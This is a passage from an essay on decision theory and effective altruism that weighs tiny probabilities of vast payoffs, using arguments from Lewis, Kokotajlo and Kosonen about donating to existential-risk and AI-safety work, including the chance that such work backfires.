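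Lewis regards 10^-10 as reasonably Pascalian, so the donor's 10^-9 is in the range he leaves open. She would have to give $1 million to reach one in a million. But Lewis notes that the answer depends on how you divide up the effort, and suggests that a chance may pass if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable division. The whole $10 billion programme has a one in 100 chance of making the difference, so the donor passes if she counts herself as part of it. That makes the test rather easy to pass, and Lewis doesn't say which divisions are reasonable.

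In the comments, another reader suggested that even a one in a trillion chance is acceptable if it rests on solid evidence, such as astronomers' records of asteroids. The reader's distrust was for probabilities that someone made up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters, but he would rather lower the estimate, perhaps a great deal, and act on the result. In the illustrative case, a donor can divide the estimate by about 30 before the nets save more people now alive. A sceptic who divides it by 1,000 should buy the nets, unless she also counts future people.

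Daniel Kokotajlo's *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018), a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the comparison with ordinary behaviour in more detail. It begins with a mugger who wants $5 to save an absurd number of lives in another dimension. Spending the same $5 on malaria nets might help to save a child who grows up to discover how to reach other dimensions and rescues everyone there. That is no less likely than the mugger's story, so the mugger has given you no reason to pay him instead of buying nets. The reply doesn't work against a charity that tries to prevent extinction, because people who work on a danger directly are more likely to prevent it than a randomly chosen child is.

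Kokotajlo thinks the real problem is that every action, including buying nets, has some extremely improbable outcomes so good or bad that they outweigh their improbability. As you count more of these outcomes, the action's expected value swings between enormous gains and enormous losses and never settles, much as in de Blanc's proof. Philosophers have proposed many ways to prevent this, but Kokotajlo argues that it is hard to find one that rules out work on existential risk without also ruling out some normal behaviour.

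Kokotajlo's argument depends on the probabilities being similar. By his figures, wearing a seat belt on a 100-mile drive has about a one in a million chance of saving your life. Engineers spend heavily to cut a reactor's yearly chance of core damage from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. In two models built by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a new researcher at MIRI has between a one in 10,000 and a one in 100 million chance of averting an existential catastrophe.

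The seat belt figure comes from counting crashes, whereas the MIRI figures come from models whose inputs are guesses. Kokotajlo accepts that his defence of the projects fails if the true chances are many orders of magnitude lower, and that supporting them would be unwise at around 10^-20. He adds that people who overestimate their chances are like someone who buys a lottery ticket after miscalculating the odds, rather than victims of a Pascal's mugging. He is right about that, but a donor who makes this mistake may still achieve nothing. In a later introduction to *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, he wrote that he still stood by the series.

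### Whether small efforts add up

Someone who ignores probabilities below a cutoff can dismiss the $1,000 donation without disputing any of the figures. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the cutoff at one in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignore. Condorcet preferred one in 144,768. The donor's chance of making a difference is far below both, though well above Monton's cutoff of one in two quadrillion. Kosonen, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, calls this reasoning the No Difference Argument and considers it the strongest of the three she examines for the view that ignoring small probabilities undermines longtermism.

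Kosonen replies with the example of an asteroid that will hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Suppose there are a million launchers, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of destroying it, and that firing one costs a little money. If they all fire, the asteroid has less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through. But if every operator follows Buffon, each treats their own chance as too small to count, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, the rule has to take account of what other people can do. Kosonen argues that the donor's chance then can't be dismissed either, because everyone working on existential risk together has a substantial chance of making a difference.

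A reader of the *Summary* objected that if you care only about outcomes, you should compare your own options rather than consider the group's chance of success, because nobody gets to choose what the whole group does. He allowed that your decision might be evidence of how similar people will decide, but doubted that this would matter enough unless the universe contains a vast number of them. This is a good objection to crediting the donor with the whole group's effect, but it doesn't affect the illustrative case, where the eight lives come from her own $1,000. She needs Kosonen's reply only if she would otherwise round 10^-9 down to zero.

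A commenter on Kokotajlo's series suggested a practical version of the same idea. If humanity spends $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, it can make ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has a one in ten million chance of saving everyone, on average one will succeed, and the money seems well spent. If each has a one in a trillion chance, all ten million together have only a one in 100,000 chance, and he would be much more sceptical. He admitted that tying the limit to humanity's budget was arbitrary, but the test does at least distinguish a small part of a promising effort from a small part of a hopeless one.

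Even in a promising effort, some dollars may reduce risk more than others. Suppose that each doubling of total spending, from $10 million up to about $10 billion, removes another tenth of a percentage point of risk, so that ten doublings remove the full point. During the first doubling, $1,000 lowers the risk by 10^-7, worth 820 expected lives. During the last, it lowers the risk by about 2 × 10^-10, worth 1.6. An early donor gets about 500 times as much for her money as a late one. This is a reason to follow Yudkowsky's advice to put more effort into a serious problem that hardly anyone is working on, but the reason gets weaker as the field grows.

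Sometimes a result needs a fixed amount of work, so that one dollar completes it and nearly every other dollar achieves nothing. Each contribution still has a chance of being decisive if nobody knows how much work is needed. If the amount is equally likely to be anything up to $10 billion, each $1,000 has a 1 in 10 million chance of completing the work, much as each vote has a small chance of breaking a tie.

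### Whether an effort might raise the risk

All the figures so far assume that safety work lowers the risk. A commenter on Thornley's post argued that the coin story is misleading here, because the stranger either helps or does nothing. In AI safety, a small chance of averting a catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing one. The commenter thought most people in the field believe that some of its respected projects make things worse, but disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone going into AI safety should take both chances into account.

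Suppose the $10 billion programme might either lower the risk by one percentage point or raise it by one.

| Chance that the programme helps | Average change in risk | Expected lives saved by $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | −1 point | 8.2 |
| 75% | −0.5 points | 4.1 |
| 51% | −0.02 points | 0.16 |
| 50% | none | 0 |
| 40% | +0.2 points | −1.6 |

The donation beats malaria nets if the programme is at least 51.5% likely to help, but the threshold is higher if the harm could be larger than the benefit. A programme with a 90% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 10% chance of raising it by ten will probably help, but it raises the risk on average. Possible harm was one of Karnofsky's doubts about SI, since he feared that its work would encourage people to build agents.

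Asteroid defence has the same difficulty. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* examines the possibility that someone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Founders Pledge doesn't consider this a major concern, but the natural danger is only about one in a million per century, so even a very small chance of misuse could outweigh the protection. This objection applies much less to telescopes that only look for asteroids.

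A voter may be wrong about which candidate is better, but she knows that her vote helps the one she chose. A donor to AI safety may not know whether her donation lowers the risk or raises it. Research that makes AI systems more reliable might prevent an accident, or it might help companies sell them sooner and so leave less time to prepare. Greaves and MacAskill think that work aimed at a particular danger is more likely to help than to backfire. That seems right for the average project, but a donor has to choose particular ones. If seven projects in ten lower the risk and the other three raise it by as much, a donor who can't tell them apart will get, on average, two-fifths of the benefit she would get if all ten lowered it. Her $1,000 would then save about three lives instead of eight.
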